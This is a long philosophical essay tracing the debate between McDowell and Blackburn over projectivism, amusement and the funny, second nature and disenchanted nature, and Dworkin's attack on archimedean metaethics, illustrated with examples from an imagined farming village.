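McDowell agreed that truth has to be earned, but he thought Blackburn had misunderstood the threat to it. He illustrated the threat with MacIntyre's *After Virtue*, which held that Stevenson was wrong about moral language in general but had accurately described the moral language that modern people still have. Suppose this is true of the village. Carol tells Dan that he should be ashamed of his indifference, and he changes his mind, but the villagers cannot distinguish giving him a reason from merely pressuring him. Carol can still say "It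 is true that Bob acted wrongly", but this shows only that she is willing to go on saying that Bob acted wrongly.

To earn a more substantial notion of truth, the villagers would need to know what makes some ways of thinking about promises better than others. They could then distinguish people who change their minds for good reasons from people who give in to skilful pressure. If their concepts were too crude for this, they would have to develop better ones, and a theory about what kinds of fact the world contains would not help them.

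McDowell puts reasons before truth. Blackburn had written in 1981 that we should not worry too much if our reactions are simply felt, because "reason follows where truth leads". McDowell thought that unless we can give reasons for preferring one sensibility to another, we have no grounds for thinking that the judgements they produce can be true. Blackburn's own account of truth in *Spreading the Word* supports McDowell here, since it depends on people having reasons to improve their attitudes.

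### Disgust and amusement

McDowell's main argument concerns what an explanation by projection has to include. In outline:

1. A projectivist explains why things seem to have a quality by saying that people respond in a certain way to a world without that quality.
2. This is an explanation only if we can say what the response is without using the concept of the quality.
3. For some qualities, we may be unable to do so.

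Disgust meets the requirement in the second step because we can describe the nausea a man feels at the smell of rotten meat without saying that the meat is disgusting. If he thinks the meat is disgusting whether or not it would disgust anyone, we can explain his mistake by saying that he has projected his nausea onto it. McDowell accepted this use of projection, but added that it may still be true that the meat is disgusting, as long as nobody misunderstands what kind of truth this is.

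Blackburn had assumed that the projective explanation also works for comedy. But suppose Dan trips over a sack, and Ann laughs from embarrassment for him while Carol laughs from amusement. If people made things seem funny by projecting an inclination to laugh, Dan's fall would seem funny to both women, but it seems funny only to Carol. The projectivist therefore has to mention her amusement, and perhaps nobody can say what amusement is except that it is finding something funny. A child would then learn to distinguish amused laughter from other kinds only by learning to find things funny. In that case, "Dan's fall seems funny to Carol because she projects her amusement" means only that it seems funny to her because she finds it funny.

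Blackburn had considered something like this in a 1980 paper on probability. He wrote that once we have projected a reaction, we will naturally describe it in the words we now apply to the world. McDowell agreed that those words might be the most natural ones, but pointed out that this does not show there are any others. If there are no others, the projectivist cannot say what people have projected.

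McDowell claimed only that *if* amusement is like this, projection cannot explain the comic. He did not claim to have proved that it is. His case about ethics is even more tentative, because he does not argue in the lecture that we cannot identify moral disapproval without the concept of wrongness. Blackburn can describe much of Carol's disapproval by what she does, as he did with his staircase of attitudes. Guilt is harder for him, because to distinguish Bob's guilt from his fear of angry neighbours, we would naturally say that Bob thinks he has done something wrong.

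### Values as siblings of sentiments

In 1981 Blackburn had contrasted realism with projectivism by saying that realists think the moral features of things are the parents of our sentiments, whereas followers of Hume think they are the children. McDowell suggested that they might be siblings. On this *no-priority view*, we can understand a value and the response suited to it only together, so neither explains the other. Someone who holds this view can agree with Hume that nothing would be funny in quite the way it is if people had no sense of humour. But it does not follow that people first had a complete response of amusement and then projected it onto the world.

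McDowell took the idea from Wiggins, who wrote in "Truth, Invention, and the Meaning of Life" (1976) that psychological states and their objects should be "equal and reciprocal partners". In "A Sensible Subjectivism?" (1987), Wiggins described how the partners might develop. People begin by grouping things that amuse them. As they argue about whether a particular thing belongs in the group, they notice more in the things and respond more selectively. A boy who laughs whenever anybody falls over may come to see that it is funnier when the person was showing off, and stop laughing when the person is hurt. By then both his amusement and his idea of what is funny have changed.

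The view also applies beyond comedy. Rossi and Tappolet ask how anyone could explain admiration without mentioning what is admirable. They conclude that a statement linking the two concepts should clarify both by showing how they are connected, rather than break one down into simpler concepts. This is how they understand Wiggins.

### Working from within

The no-priority view also changes how people may earn truth. According to McDowell, a serious projectivist about comedy would first have to rank senses of humour by a standard that does not depend on finding things funny, and then say that the really funny things are those that amuse people with the best sense of humour. It is hard to see where this standard would come from. Moral standards would not work, because a joke can be in very bad taste and still be extremely funny. Even if we knew what a sense of humour was for, we probably could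 not use that to decide which of two jokes was better.

McDowell proposed starting with what is funny, rather than with a ranking of senses of humour. Suppose a villager watches a farce and laughs only when a character's trousers fall down. His neighbour also notices that the character spent the first act lecturing everybody about dignity. She understands more of what is funny in the scene, which is a reason to think she has the more discriminating sense of humour.

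Similarly, in ethics people may use any moral concept that survives criticism, including criticism based on other moral concepts. If Carol wonders whether she is too attached to loyalty, she can think about fairness, cruelty and what the villagers owe to strangers. McDowell denied that this guarantees success. People with supposedly blunt senses of humour might accuse their critics of presenting their own taste as objective, and they might be right. MacIntyre might also turn out to be right about modern moral language. The only way to find out is to examine the reasons people still have.

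This is a reasonable account of moral criticism, but Blackburn's was much the same, as his use of Neurath's boat shows. McDowell's description fits a projectivist who tries to derive every standard from the benefits of cooperation. Blackburn sometimes sounded as if he were doing this, but his theory did not require it.

### Blackburn's demand that ethics be placed

Blackburn had already replied in 1985 to the suggestion that people could earn truth from within. He said that it avoids a task philosophers cannot avoid, which is to *place* moral thinking, or finding things funny, among the other kinds of fact in the world. For this purpose it is no use citing the truth of moral judgements, because nobody has a theory of how those truths lead people to know about them. He wanted support for conditionals such as these:

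- If Ann's plate had not been round, she would not have believed that it was.
- If Bob had not acted wrongly, Carol would not have believed that he had.

The way sight works supports the first, but Blackburn did not think that the realist had anything comparable to support the second.

The first of McDowell's three answers was that Blackburn was still arguing against intuitionists. Someone who earns truth from within shows how her judgement that Bob acted wrongly fits into what McDowell called the space of reasons, the network of relations in which one thought justifies another. She does not simply announce the judgement and claim to have detected the wrongness. Any of her moral judgements, including this one, can be challenged, but she does not have to begin by suspending them all at once.

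In his second answer, McDowell questioned Blackburn's list of the kinds of fact the world contains, which left out values before Blackburn had asked whether any moral judgements are true. McDowell thought that we cannot know in advance what facts there can be, because a fact is just what a true sentence states, and we can tell which sentences might be true only by using the ways of thinking we already understand. This allows a different defence of the conditional about Bob. Carol can say that if he had been ill, she would have had no good reason to condemn him, and so would not have done so. To show that her reasons are good, she has to rely on other moral judgements. Blackburn wanted a causal mechanism instead, but McDowell thought this was only because he had already decided what kinds of fact there are.

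Carol's defence has a limit, as the case of the villager who hates outsiders shows. He can say that if his neighbour had been born in the village, he would have had no reason to condemn her. This may accurately describe how he thinks, but her being an outsider is a bad reason to condemn her. McDowell would agree, on moral grounds. McDowell's answer therefore depends on whether people have good enough moral grounds to settle such cases, as he admitted when he said that success was not guaranteed.

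In his third answer, McDowell conceded that it is worth trying to place ethics and humour. He thought it plausible that a scientific description of the world would mention neither values nor funny things, although he denied that only what appears in such a description can be a fact. Finding things funny can seem a much stranger thing to do than seeing shapes, and he said it would be obscurantist to refuse an explanation. He also accepted that the benefits of cooperation partly explain why adults teach children to care about ethics. But he did not see why such explanations should favour projection. An explanation might account for a sentiment and a value together, just as a history of chess might explain how people came to have both the rules and the ambition to checkmate.

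This last answer is the most useful because it separates Blackburn's story about the farmers from his claim that they project attitudes onto a world without values. McDowell could accept the story and still reject the claim. But he did not offer his own explanation, and he did not know what one would look like for humour.

### Whether psychologists can identify the sentiments

The American philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson have tried to show that we can identify some sentiments independently. In *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023), they argue that certain emotions, including anger, are natural kinds, which psychologists can recognise by their usual causes, how they feel and what they make people want to do. Each emotion also involves an appraisal. When we are angry, for example, we see something as an offence. Philosophers can then ask what really counts as an offence, and so what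 anger fits. If this is right, at least some sentiments pass McDowell's test.

Yao (2024), in *Priorities*, doubts that D'Arms and Jacobson can keep values out of their account of the emotions. The scientific evidence about anger does not show whether anger fits offences in general, only wrongdoing, or any obstruction by another person. Choosing among these requires judging when anger is appropriate. Yao makes a similar point about Ben, who in an example from the book is ashamed that his parents were poor immigrants. Beth tells him he can't help who his parents are. D'Arms and Jacobson say this is the wrong kind of reason, because it doesn't bear on whether his shame fits. Yao replies that Beth may mean that people should base their self-esteem only on what they are responsible for, and that someone who did so would see nothing shameful here.

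Yao also notices that gratitude, love and hope are missing from the provisional list of natural emotions. A parent who wonders whether to teach her daughter to be grateful has no reason to wait for psychologists to decide whether gratitude belongs on the list. Likewise, the difference between being cross with someone and resenting him may matter a great deal in a friendship, even if scientists don't need the distinction.

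These are good objections to using natural emotions as a standard for ethics. *Rational Sentimentalism* does something like this, since it treats people's near inability to stop caring about something as support for thinking it gives them reasons. *The alchemists* (2025) also questions whether D'Arms and Jacobson can ground certain values in facts about sentiments while treating the facts about those values as fundamental. But Blackburn needs psychology only to identify which state anger is. He can then ask, as a moral question, whether Carol ought to be angry with Bob, and he never claimed that a natural response justifies itself.

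Treating amusement as a bare reaction may also fail to separate it from the idea of the funny. D'Arms quotes the American philosopher David Velleman, who held that a reaction becomes a case of valuing once people regulate it by their idea of what it makes sense to feel. On this view, amusement could come first and the concept of the funny later. People do sometimes laugh at a joke they judge to be feeble, so being amused by something is not the same as judging it funny. But the joke may still *seem* funny to them, much as a straight stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight, and this description of how the joke seems uses the word "funny" again.

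### Blackburn's later replies

Philosophers often write the link between a quality and a response as a statement with "if and only if". *Response-Dependence Theories* gives the example that a thing is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions, and traces the term "response-dependent" to the philosopher Mark Johnston in 1989. Blackburn discussed such statements in *Circles, finks, smells and biconditionals* (1993). The corresponding statement about comedy would be:

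> A thing is funny if and only if it merits amusement.

If amusement is just finding something funny, this means that a thing is funny if and only if it merits being found funny. That is surely true, but it is equally true that a thing is square if and only if it merits being found square. The statement therefore doesn't show how comedy differs from geometry, although McDowell thinks that people's responses matter to comedy in a way that they don't to geometry.

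According to Ross and Turner, Blackburn argued in *Ruling Passions* that neither values nor people's supposed capacity to perceive them explains anything. They answer that this depends on whether explanations have to avoid values altogether, which is what McDowell and Blackburn disagree about. They are right that Blackburn cannot just assume his own answer to that question, but the same is true of McDowell.

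Blackburn illustrated his charge of complacency with a bully who teases a shy new boy at a boarding school. If moral judgement is a kind of seeing, the bully can say that he just sees that the teasing is appropriate, and that anyone who objects is blind to it. Blackburn thought this gave the bully "a perfect defence" against criticism. Critics who separate input from output, as Blackburn does, can point to the boy's fear and ask whether teasing is a decent response to it.

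Ross and Turner reply that both theories offer the same ways of changing the bully's mind. On Blackburn's theory, a critic tries to change the bully's general attitudes to suffering, and on McDowell's, the critic tries to change how he sees the boy, but both rely on upbringing, examples and argument. A person who sees things one way may learn to see them another, just as someone who hears only noise in jazz may learn to hear more. McDowell's 1987 lecture contains a further reply, since he said there that no moral judgement is beyond criticism and based knowledge of values on responding to reasons. To defend himself, the bully has to say why the boy's fear makes the teasing appropriate, not just report what he sees, and it is hard to imagine a good answer.

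### Whether the no-priority view explains anything

Yao complains that philosophers have dismissed no-priority views as circular without discussing McDowell's reasons for them. On her reading, his reasons come from the claim that people can understand a word like "shameful" only if they are familiar with the values and practices that give it a point. A philosopher who tries to define it without relying on any of these will end up talking about something else. If that is right, it is no objection that McDowell explains the shameful in terms of shame and shame in terms of the shameful, because no better definition is available.

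This defends the circle as a description, but a circular description can be accurate without explaining anything. Wiggins's account of how a value and a response develop together comes closer to an explanation, and it is also the part Blackburn can most easily accept. For example, a baby laughs at peekaboo long before she has any concept of the funny, and her parents can recognise her delight without asking whether the game merits it. As she grows up, other people share some of her laughter and discourage the rest, and she learns to see jokes she would once have missed. By adulthood, there may be no way to say what amuses her without using the concept of the funny.

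McDowell can say that an adult's amusement does not come before her sense of what is funny, and Blackburn can accept this while saying that the whole development began with a baby's response. The argument from comedy therefore counts against a projectivist who cites an adult's amusement to explain why a joke seems funny to her. It does not count against one who claims that people without any concept of the funny gradually acquired one by laughing, imitating and correcting one another. Blackburn's account of the farmers makes this second kind of claim about ethics, and he can begin it with Ann's anger at being left to harvest alone, which we can recognise before anyone in the village has the idea of a wrong.

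## Disenchanted nature and second nature, 1994 to 2006

Blackburn starts with creatures that have needs and reactions but no values, and asks how they came to speak of right and wrong. In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell asked why philosophers feel that they have to start there. He thought the feeling came from a picture of nature that few of them had examined, and that had caused trouble in the theory of perception as well as in ethics. He worked out the ethical side of his answer in "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995).

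### The realm of law and the space of reasons

McDowell, as quoted in Macdonald's *The Two Natures*, contrasts two kinds of explanation. One presents an event as "a particular instance of how things generally tend to happen". The other shows that what someone thinks or does is, or comes close to being, what it rationally ought to be. Suppose Carol sets out to help Ann with the harvest and slips on a wet stone. We explain the slip by saying that smooth soles usually slide on wet stone. We explain her setting out by saying that she had promised to help and that this was a good reason to go.

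McDowell said that explanations of the second kind place things in the space of reasons, a phrase he took from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. Explanations of the first kind place things in what he called the *realm of law*. Wright (1996), in *Human Nature*, describes this realm as containing causal connections but no purpose or meaning. A physiologist could describe every nerve signal and muscle contraction in Carol's walk without using the word "promise".

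McDowell did not regret the rise of modern science. Educated people in the Middle Ages could treat nature as "a book of lessons for us", and in a passage that the London Review of Books' *Mind and World* quotes, he called it progress that nobody can now take this idea seriously. His complaint was about what philosophers inferred from the success of science. In outline, they reason like this:

1. Natural scientists explain things by finding laws, and their explanations mention no values or reasons.
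2. Nature contains only what natural scientists describe in this way.
3. Human beings and their moral thinking are part of nature.
4. So either moral standards are somehow made out of value-free facts, or they come from outside nature.

McDowell accepted the first and third steps but rejected the second, which turns a sensible policy for physicists into a claim about everything there is. He used Weber's word "disenchanted" for nature as described in the second step, and he thought only "bad metaphysics" makes people believe they must construct ethical standards out of facts about disenchanted nature. McDowell (2011) still drew this distinction in his Aquinas Lecture. He called scientists' understanding of their goals perfectly correct and objected only to the conception of nature that philosophers had drawn from it.

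On the disenchanted view, as Reynolds (2014) describes it, meaning and value are subjective projections. McDowell thought that a projectivist like Blackburn had accepted the second step of the argument and was trying to recover as much of ethics as he could from people's attitudes. The projectivist may recover nearly all of it, as Blackburn hoped to, but McDowell thought he need never have given it up.

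*Mind and World* is mainly about perception, where McDowell found the same mistake. When a greengrocer sees a red apple and comes to believe that it is red, her experience seems to justify her belief. But if the experience is only an event in the realm of law, it can cause the belief, as a blow to the head might, but can't give her a reason for it. If instead only beliefs can justify beliefs, nothing outside her thinking seems to constrain it. *Diminished Rationality and the Space of Reasons* (Tumulty 2008) explains how McDowell avoids this choice. He says that seeing an apple is a natural event that already belongs to the space of reasons, because the greengrocer takes in *that the apple is red*, which she can cite as a reason.

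McDowell's argument therefore applies to reasons of every kind, not only to values. Anyone who removes every reason from nature removes the physicist's reasons for believing in a law of motion along with Carol's reason for helping Ann. Blackburn could reply that he does not remove reasons, since he thinks that calling something a reason expresses a favourable attitude to letting it guide people. McDowell would then ask whether we can understand that attitude without already knowing what a reason is, having asked a parallel question about amusement in 1987.

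### Neither reduction nor a separate realm

McDowell had to find a position between what he called *bald naturalism* and *rampant platonism*. The bald naturalist accepts that nature is the realm of law and hopes to fit talk about reasons into it, perhaps by showing that reasons are complicated patterns of cause and effect. The rampant platonist holds that reasons form a structure of their own, with no connection to anything human. This protects reasons from reduction but makes it a mystery how an animal with a human brain could learn about them. Tumulty adds that if reason were alien to human beings, it would be hard to see how they could be responsible for failing to follow it.

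McDowell agreed with the platonist that a reason may exist even if a particular person cannot recognise it. But he denied that reasons are alien to human life, because human beings learn to recognise them as a normal part of growing up. Philosophers now often classify his position as a *liberal naturalism*. Dimitrakos (2020), in *Integrating first and second nature*, explains this as an umbrella term for views that place normative things, such as reasons, within nature.

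### What an upbringing gives

Aristotle observed that people become honest or brave through practice, under correction, until acting well comes naturally to them. McDowell called the result *second nature* and extended the idea from virtue to reason in general. *First nature* is what human beings have through biology alone.

McDowell used the German word *Bildung*, or formation, for the process by which upbringing teaches a person to recognise reasons. Suppose a girl of four takes her brother's bread. Her parents make her give it back, ask how she would feel in his place, and call what she did unfair. Over the next few years she hears them use the word for many other things, such as pushing into a queue or blaming the dog for a broken jug. One day she objects that the harvesters have left a deaf man out of a conversation about his own wages, a case nobody has taught her. McDowell would say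 that her upbringing has opened her eyes to a reason that was there before she could recognise it. He put language at the centre of this process, and in a phrase that Tumulty quotes, he described a language as a store of "historically accumulated wisdom about what is a reason for what".

In *Moral Realism without Values*, Birondo (2006) draws on McDowell to give a plain account of the idea that reasons are "there", on which the reasons for acting are simply some of the morally relevant facts of the situation. In one example, Ann's corn is ripe, rain is coming and Bob has promised to help. A meteorologist can tell Bob that rain is coming, and his attitudes will not change that fact. But a description of the realm of law leaves out the fact that the rain *counts in favour* of his going today. A realist of Birondo's kind must defend the claim that some judgements about what counts in favour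 of what are correct, but need not say what sort of thing a moral value is.

Birondo also answers the American philosopher Charles Larmore, who thought McDowell had given up comparing moral knowledge to perception by 1987, when McDowell began to speak of people's susceptibility to reasons. Larmore considered the comparison hopeless anyway. We can see that an act is cruel, but he thought it made no sense to say we see that it ought not to happen. Birondo thinks Larmore has misunderstood McDowell's realism. *Mind and World* supports Birondo, since McDowell uses the metaphor of opened eyes there for the process by which people become susceptible to reasons.

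McDowell's view of upbringing also affects how he understands emotion. According to Longworth (2023), in *Review of Reason in Nature*, McDowell made the general claim comparatively late in his work that rationality transforms the capacities humans share with other animals, including perception, motivation and bodily action. A dog growls when another dog takes its bone. Ann's anger at Bob, by contrast, includes a view about what he owed her, and she would stop being angry if she learned that he had been ill. On the transformative view, this moral opinion is part of her anger, not an addition to a state she shares with the dog. If this is right, Blackburn cannot divide an adult's moral judgement into an animal reaction and something else. He can still say, as his account of the farmers requires, that creatures with simpler reactions came first.

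### The wolf that asks why

The British philosopher Philippa Foot hoped to base ethics on what the members of a species need. In her view, wolves need to hunt together, so a wolf that eats without joining the hunt is defective, much like one with poor eyesight. Human beings need to be able to rely on promises, so a person who breaks them is defective too. McDowell shared Foot's wish for a naturalistic ethics, but argued in "Two Sorts of Naturalism" that facts about what a species needs cannot provide this basis once its members can reason.

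McDowell imagined that a wolf acquires reason. Until then it hunted with the pack because that is what wolves do. Now it can picture hanging back while the others run down the deer, then pushing in to eat. It asks why it should pull its weight, and somebody tells it that wolves need to hunt together.

This does not answer the question, for two reasons. The first is logical. McDowell borrowed Anscombe's observation that "human beings have thirty-two teeth" does not imply that any particular human being has thirty-two. Similarly, wolves may need to cooperate even if this wolf, on this occasion, will eat just as well without cooperating. The second reason would apply even if the wolf shared the need. A creature that can reason can step back from any impulse or need and ask whether to act on it, and repeating that the need is natural does not answer that question.

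McDowell thought the wolf can still have a reason to hunt. If it has learned to care about fairness, it can recognise that it would be unfair to eat a deer that the others took risks to catch. But this reason need not persuade an intelligent wolf with a different upbringing. Plato's opponents demanded an argument that would convince a clever person with no ethical outlook that he ought to be just. McDowell thought philosophers should stop trying to supply one, since a reason can exist even if someone is unmoved by it.

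He left two roles for facts about human needs. They limit what second nature can be like, since no upbringing could produce people who were content without sleep or company. They are also considerations that people can weigh when they reflect. Carol may well defend promising by saying that the villagers cannot bring in their harvests without it. She is then thinking ethically about a natural fact, not deriving her ethics from a fact that would persuade someone with no ethical outlook.

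This is a strong argument against the naturalism McDowell was criticising, but it has little force against Blackburn's. Blackburn never claimed that his account of why we came to value promises gives anyone a reason to keep them. He can tell the story of the wolf almost as McDowell does. A wolf that reflects on whether to hunt will have to consult what it cares about, because a list of what wolves need does not settle the question. If it cares about fairness, it will hunt. The example does not favour McDowell's description of such a wolf as recognising a reason over Blackburn's description of it as bringing one of its concerns to bear.

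### Repairing an outlook from inside it

McDowell argued that people can criticise the ethical outlook their parents taught them, even if nothing outside that outlook can justify it to an outsider. He used Neurath's image of sailors repairing their ship at sea, as Blackburn had before him. McDowell also took the image to show that no one should expect a scientific description of nature, or anything else, to serve as a dry dock in which to inspect the whole ship at once.

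McDowell also says that people who think about the world are under "a standing obligation to reflect" on whether the connections they treat as rational really are so, and must be willing to change their concepts if reflection gives them reason to (quoted in Norris 2011, *'Second Nature', Knowledge, and Normativity*). The passage is about beliefs drawn from experience, but McDowell held the same view about ethics. On his view, people acquire this obligation along with their second nature, because learning to respond to reasons includes learning that they can be mistaken about what counts as a reason.

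Suppose Carol grew up among people who despise outsiders but who also taught her that nobody deserves blame for what he cannot help. When her neighbours turn a newcomer's child away from the well, she realises that the child did not choose where to be born. She is using one part of her upbringing to criticise another. McDowell held that even someone who transforms a tradition has to start from it, because she must be able to make herself understood by people who have not yet changed their minds. Carol can do this because her neighbours accept the principle about blame and would appeal to it themselves if anyone blamed their own children for the poor soil.

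But a village might have no such principle. Lovibond (2019) says in *Between Tradition and Criticism* that this kind of naturalism leaves room for "just as much intellectual autonomy as there actually is in our lives". That seems the right answer to someone who fears that an inherited language must keep its speakers from thinking for themselves, but it leaves open how much autonomy they have. If Carol's tradition contained nothing she could use to criticise the hatred of outsiders, she might reflect conscientiously all her life and go on hating them.

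McDowell had already argued against Williams that scientists too judge their methods from inside an inherited practice. A review of *The Engaged Intellect* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his view that scientists can still get things right, because their standards "stand up to reflective scrutiny". The reviewer remarks that this sets a rather low threshold for realism. Blackburn meets it, since he also thinks that moral standards are as good as they prove to be under criticism. McDowell would probably not object to the low threshold, because he wanted to show that ethics needs no deeper support, but it makes it harder for him to say what Blackburn's theory leaves out.

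### What Blackburn was asking for

In *Ruling Passions*, Blackburn wanted a naturalistic ethics, one that fits people's understanding of morality together with the rest of what they know about the world. He did not think this handed ethics over to science, since a biologist cannot tell someone whether to forgive another person. He opposed a tradition, strongest in Kant, that treats a human being as half beast and half something higher. Times Higher Education's *A divided creature wrestles with its competing desires* (1999) describes his alternative as a single human nature in which feeling and virtue exist together. McDowell intended his idea of a *second* nature to do away with the old division too, although it can sound like a gentler version of it.

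Blackburn asked, as he had in 1985, for an explanation of how moral judgement arose. At one time there were animals on earth but no moral judgements, and now people condemn one another for breaking promises. An explanation of how villagers learned to predict frost can mention the frost, because it killed the seedlings of anyone who guessed wrong. If McDowell says that the villagers came to recognise reasons for keeping promises, Blackburn will ask what effect those reasons had that corresponds to the frost killing the seedlings. He can accept that Carol's reasons explain, in the ordinary way, why she went to Ann's field, but he wants to know how there came to be creatures whose actions can be explained that way.

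This is a fair request, and someone can make it without believing that nature contains only what physicists describe. A person who asks how humans came to have music need not think that music is unreal. McDowell's argument about disenchantment therefore applies to Blackburn only if Blackburn also assumes that the explanation must leave the world without values. Some of his remarks suggest this assumption, such as his demand that philosophers place ethics among other kinds of fact without citing any moral truths, but the account of the farmers does not depend on it.

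Blackburn also objected that an upbringing can make people cruel. A boy's uncles take him to dogfights from the age of six. By sixteen he can judge a dog's courage at a glance, talks easily about which wounds are creditable, and thinks people who feel sorry for the losing dog are soft. He has acquired these habits of thought and action through practice and correction, within a tradition that has its own vocabulary, and they are as much second nature to him as kindness is to Carol.

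Blackburn illustrated the point in *Ruling Passions* with the word "cute". Men may learn to find women cute when these women behave like children and threaten nobody, and such men will agree about which women are cute. Blackburn thought that if we can say only that these men are sensitive to cuteness and other people are not, we can no longer say what is wrong with these men. He again proposed separating input from output and asking whether anyone should be charmed by such behaviour.

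McDowell always had in mind a *decent* upbringing, so he need not say that the boy's eyes are open to anything. *Second Nature, Phronesis, and Ethical Outlooks* helps to explain what he ought to say instead. A successful moral education gives a person both practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*) and a particular ethical outlook, but McDowell tends not to distinguish the two. Once we do, we can say that the boy has an outlook but lacks wisdom. But we base that judgement on what happens to the dogs. We cannot base it on the idea of second nature, which applies to both the boy and Carol.

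Neither philosopher is better able to change the boy's mind, for the reasons Ross and Turner gave in the case of the school bully. Blackburn is right that "second nature" provides no test for telling a good upbringing from a bad one. But McDowell did not offer it as a test, and he would have said that demanding one from outside all ethical outlooks was another result of the bad metaphysics.

### Doubts about the split between law and reasons

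Critics have also asked whether the term "second nature" explains how a human animal comes to respond to reasons or merely labels the fact that it does. At a colloquium with McDowell in Münster in 1999, Gubeljic, Link and colleagues presented him with a dilemma in *Nature and Second Nature*. McDowell had written that our ability to acquire a second nature gives reason a "foothold in the realm of law", because it depends on potentialities a normal human organism is born with. A natural scientist can study a newborn's potential to learn to walk, but can a natural scientist also study its potential to learn what counts as a reason?

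- If this potential belongs to the realm of law, a process that laws govern has to turn into one that they do not, and McDowell has not said how.
- If the potential lies outside the realm of law, then even a newborn's first nature is not fully part of that realm, and the promised foothold disappears.

At the same colloquium, Sean Greenberg and Marcus Willaschek compared McDowell's problem to one of Kant's. Kant had trouble finding room for free thought and action in a nature where everything happens according to laws. McDowell's conception of nature has room for them, but Greenberg and Willaschek argued that this leaves him with the reverse problem. If Carol walks to the field because she has a good reason to go, he has to explain how laws can also govern the movements of her legs.

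Part of this difficulty seems to come from treating laws and reasons as rival forces. In chess, a bishop obeys the laws of motion whether the move is good or bad, but those laws don't distinguish a good move from a blunder. Similarly, physical laws may cover every event in a child's brain while she learns about fairness, even if we can describe what she has learned only with words like "reason" and "unfair". The dilemma is a bigger problem for McDowell when he writes as though the two realms contained different things than when he writes of two ways of understanding things.

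This does not yet explain how the child learns, and McDowell declined to say. In a 1999 reply that Macdonald quotes, he said that he wanted to sidestep the demand to unify first and second nature in any substantial way. He thought the only unity the idea of nature needed was a contrast with the supernatural. Children come to respond to reasons as part of their normal maturation, just as they later develop secondary sexual characteristics, and he thought this was enough to show that there is nothing "spooky" about responding to reasons.

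Tumulty defends this restraint. On her reading, McDowell introduced second nature to answer the charge that he was a rampant platonist, which required only one plausible way of thinking of reason as fully human. Psychologists can investigate the order in which children acquire concepts, and biologists how the capacity for language evolved. Those are good questions, but a philosopher who insists on answering them may be trying once more to build reasons out of materials from the realm of law.

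The comparison with puberty is better than it may look. People knew that growing a beard was not supernatural long before anyone had heard of hormones. But those who asked how beards grow were not being superstitious, and they learned something worth knowing. Blackburn's question about ethics may be harmless in the same way. McDowell also relies on what *normally* happens to human beings, and Tumulty shows that this causes further difficulties. Some people reach biological maturity without ever acquiring language. They live with others and share much of their social life, but because McDowell explains human experience by conceptual capacities, he cannot easily say that they have experience in his sense.

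Blackburn and McDowell argued in print again in *McDowell and His Critics* (2006), which contains Blackburn's chapter "Julius Caesar and George Berkeley Play Leapfrog" and a reply by McDowell. Macdonald's essay in the same volume uses biology to attack the contrast between law and reasons. McDowell had conceded that other animals also have a second nature. A sheepdog, for example, is not born knowing what to do when the shepherd whistles. So the important line is between responding to reasons and everything else, not between first and second nature. Macdonald then asks why scientists should be able to explain how the dog matures but not how the child does.

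Macdonald thinks McDowell has too narrow an idea of science. When a biologist says that the heart's function is to pump blood, she means, roughly, that hearts exist today because the hearts of earlier animals pumped blood and so helped those animals to reproduce. Her claim is not a law. A heart that stops pumping breaks no law of physics, but it fails to perform its function. Biology therefore already contains a kind of standard. This standard does not reduce to physics or chemistry, because two physically identical structures can have different functions if they have different histories. Philosophers known as teleosemanticists explain the content of thoughts in the same way. Macdonald adds that natural selection is not the only process that gives things functions. When a trainer rewards a dog for lying down, the behaviour persists because of its effects. A child's habit of sharing may likewise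 persist because adults praise it, so upbringing might be another process of selection.

McDowell could answer with his own example of a wolf. Suppose evolution or training has given the wolf a disposition whose function is to keep the pack fed. Once the wolf can reason, it can ask why it should do what the disposition is for, and it cannot find the answer in the disposition's history. Similarly, the villagers' hatred of outsiders may do exactly what it did for their ancestors and still be vile. Showing that a disposition is working properly does not settle whether there is reason to go along with it.

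That reply protects McDowell's claim that reasons are a distinct subject. But Macdonald's proposal was about explanation, and the reply does not show that the ability to ask the wolf's question has no scientific explanation. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor, reviewing *Mind and World* in the London Review of Books, complained that McDowell needed to be a naturalist and a dualist at once. McDowell can escape the complaint if he means only that there are two ways of making sense of a human life, but then he has no ground for ruling out in advance a biological and psychological history of how animals came to live lives that must be understood in both ways.

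McDowell needs such a history more than he admitted. Upbringing explains how a child enters a practice that her parents already have, but the first people to give one another reasons had no parents who did so. Tumulty notes that McDowell conceded in a footnote that how rational animals first evolved is a good question, though he thought it came as close as a good question can to those he wanted to exorcise. Blackburn at least tries to answer it with his account of the farmers, because he begins with creatures that nobody has taught to be fair.

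## Whether any disagreement is left, since 1996

By the mid-1990s Blackburn was willing to say that some moral judgements are true, that people know them to be true, and that they would be true whatever anyone thought. Realists say the same, so critics asked what he still denied. If he denied nothing that realists claim, it is hard to see what he and McDowell still disagreed about.

### Dworkin on standing outside morality

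In *Objectivity and Truth* (1996), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked philosophers who claim to judge morality as a whole without relying on any moral opinion. He called them archimedeans, after Archimedes, who said he could move the earth if he had somewhere to stand. An archimedean agrees that genocide is wrong and denies only that it is *really* or *objectively* wrong, which he thinks he can do without taking sides in any moral dispute.

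Suppose Carol says that kicking dogs for fun is wrong, then adds that she is not just venting her feelings, that her claim is true, that it is objectively true, and that it would be true even if nobody believed it. An archimedean accepts her first remark as ordinary morality and rejects the others as bad metaphysics. Dworkin, whose own example was abortion, argued that the added remarks only repeat or clarify the moral judgement. A man who calls soccer worthless may admit that this is just his taste, and Carol says "objectively" to deny that her view of dog-kicking is like that. Anyone who contradicts her implies that kicking dogs is not wrong in a village where everyone approves of it, which is itself a moral opinion.

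Dworkin then looked for some other meaning that an archimedean could reject without entering the moral argument. One possibility was that Carol means that wrongness acts directly on her nervous system, through special moral particles that Dworkin called "morons". But nobody who calls an act objectively wrong believes in morons, so a philosopher who denies that they exist has not disagreed with her. Dworkin found no neutral position in the debate about secondary qualities either. If genocide is wicked only because it outrages most people, it would stop being wicked if it stopped outraging them. Both this claim and its denial are moral claims. This argument does not apply to McDowell, who spoke of the responses that acts merit.

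BEARS, an online review service at Brown University, published responses to Dworkin's article. In his, Blackburn (1996) welcomed Dworkin's reading of "objectively" and pointed out that he had defended it himself since 1980. He said it still left him work to do, because his was "an explanatory project, not an adversarial one". He wanted to know how people can call judgements true and reason about them when the function of those judgements is to move people to act. An economist can explain how people came to use money without buying anything, and Blackburn thought he could likewise explain moral judgement without making moral judgements.

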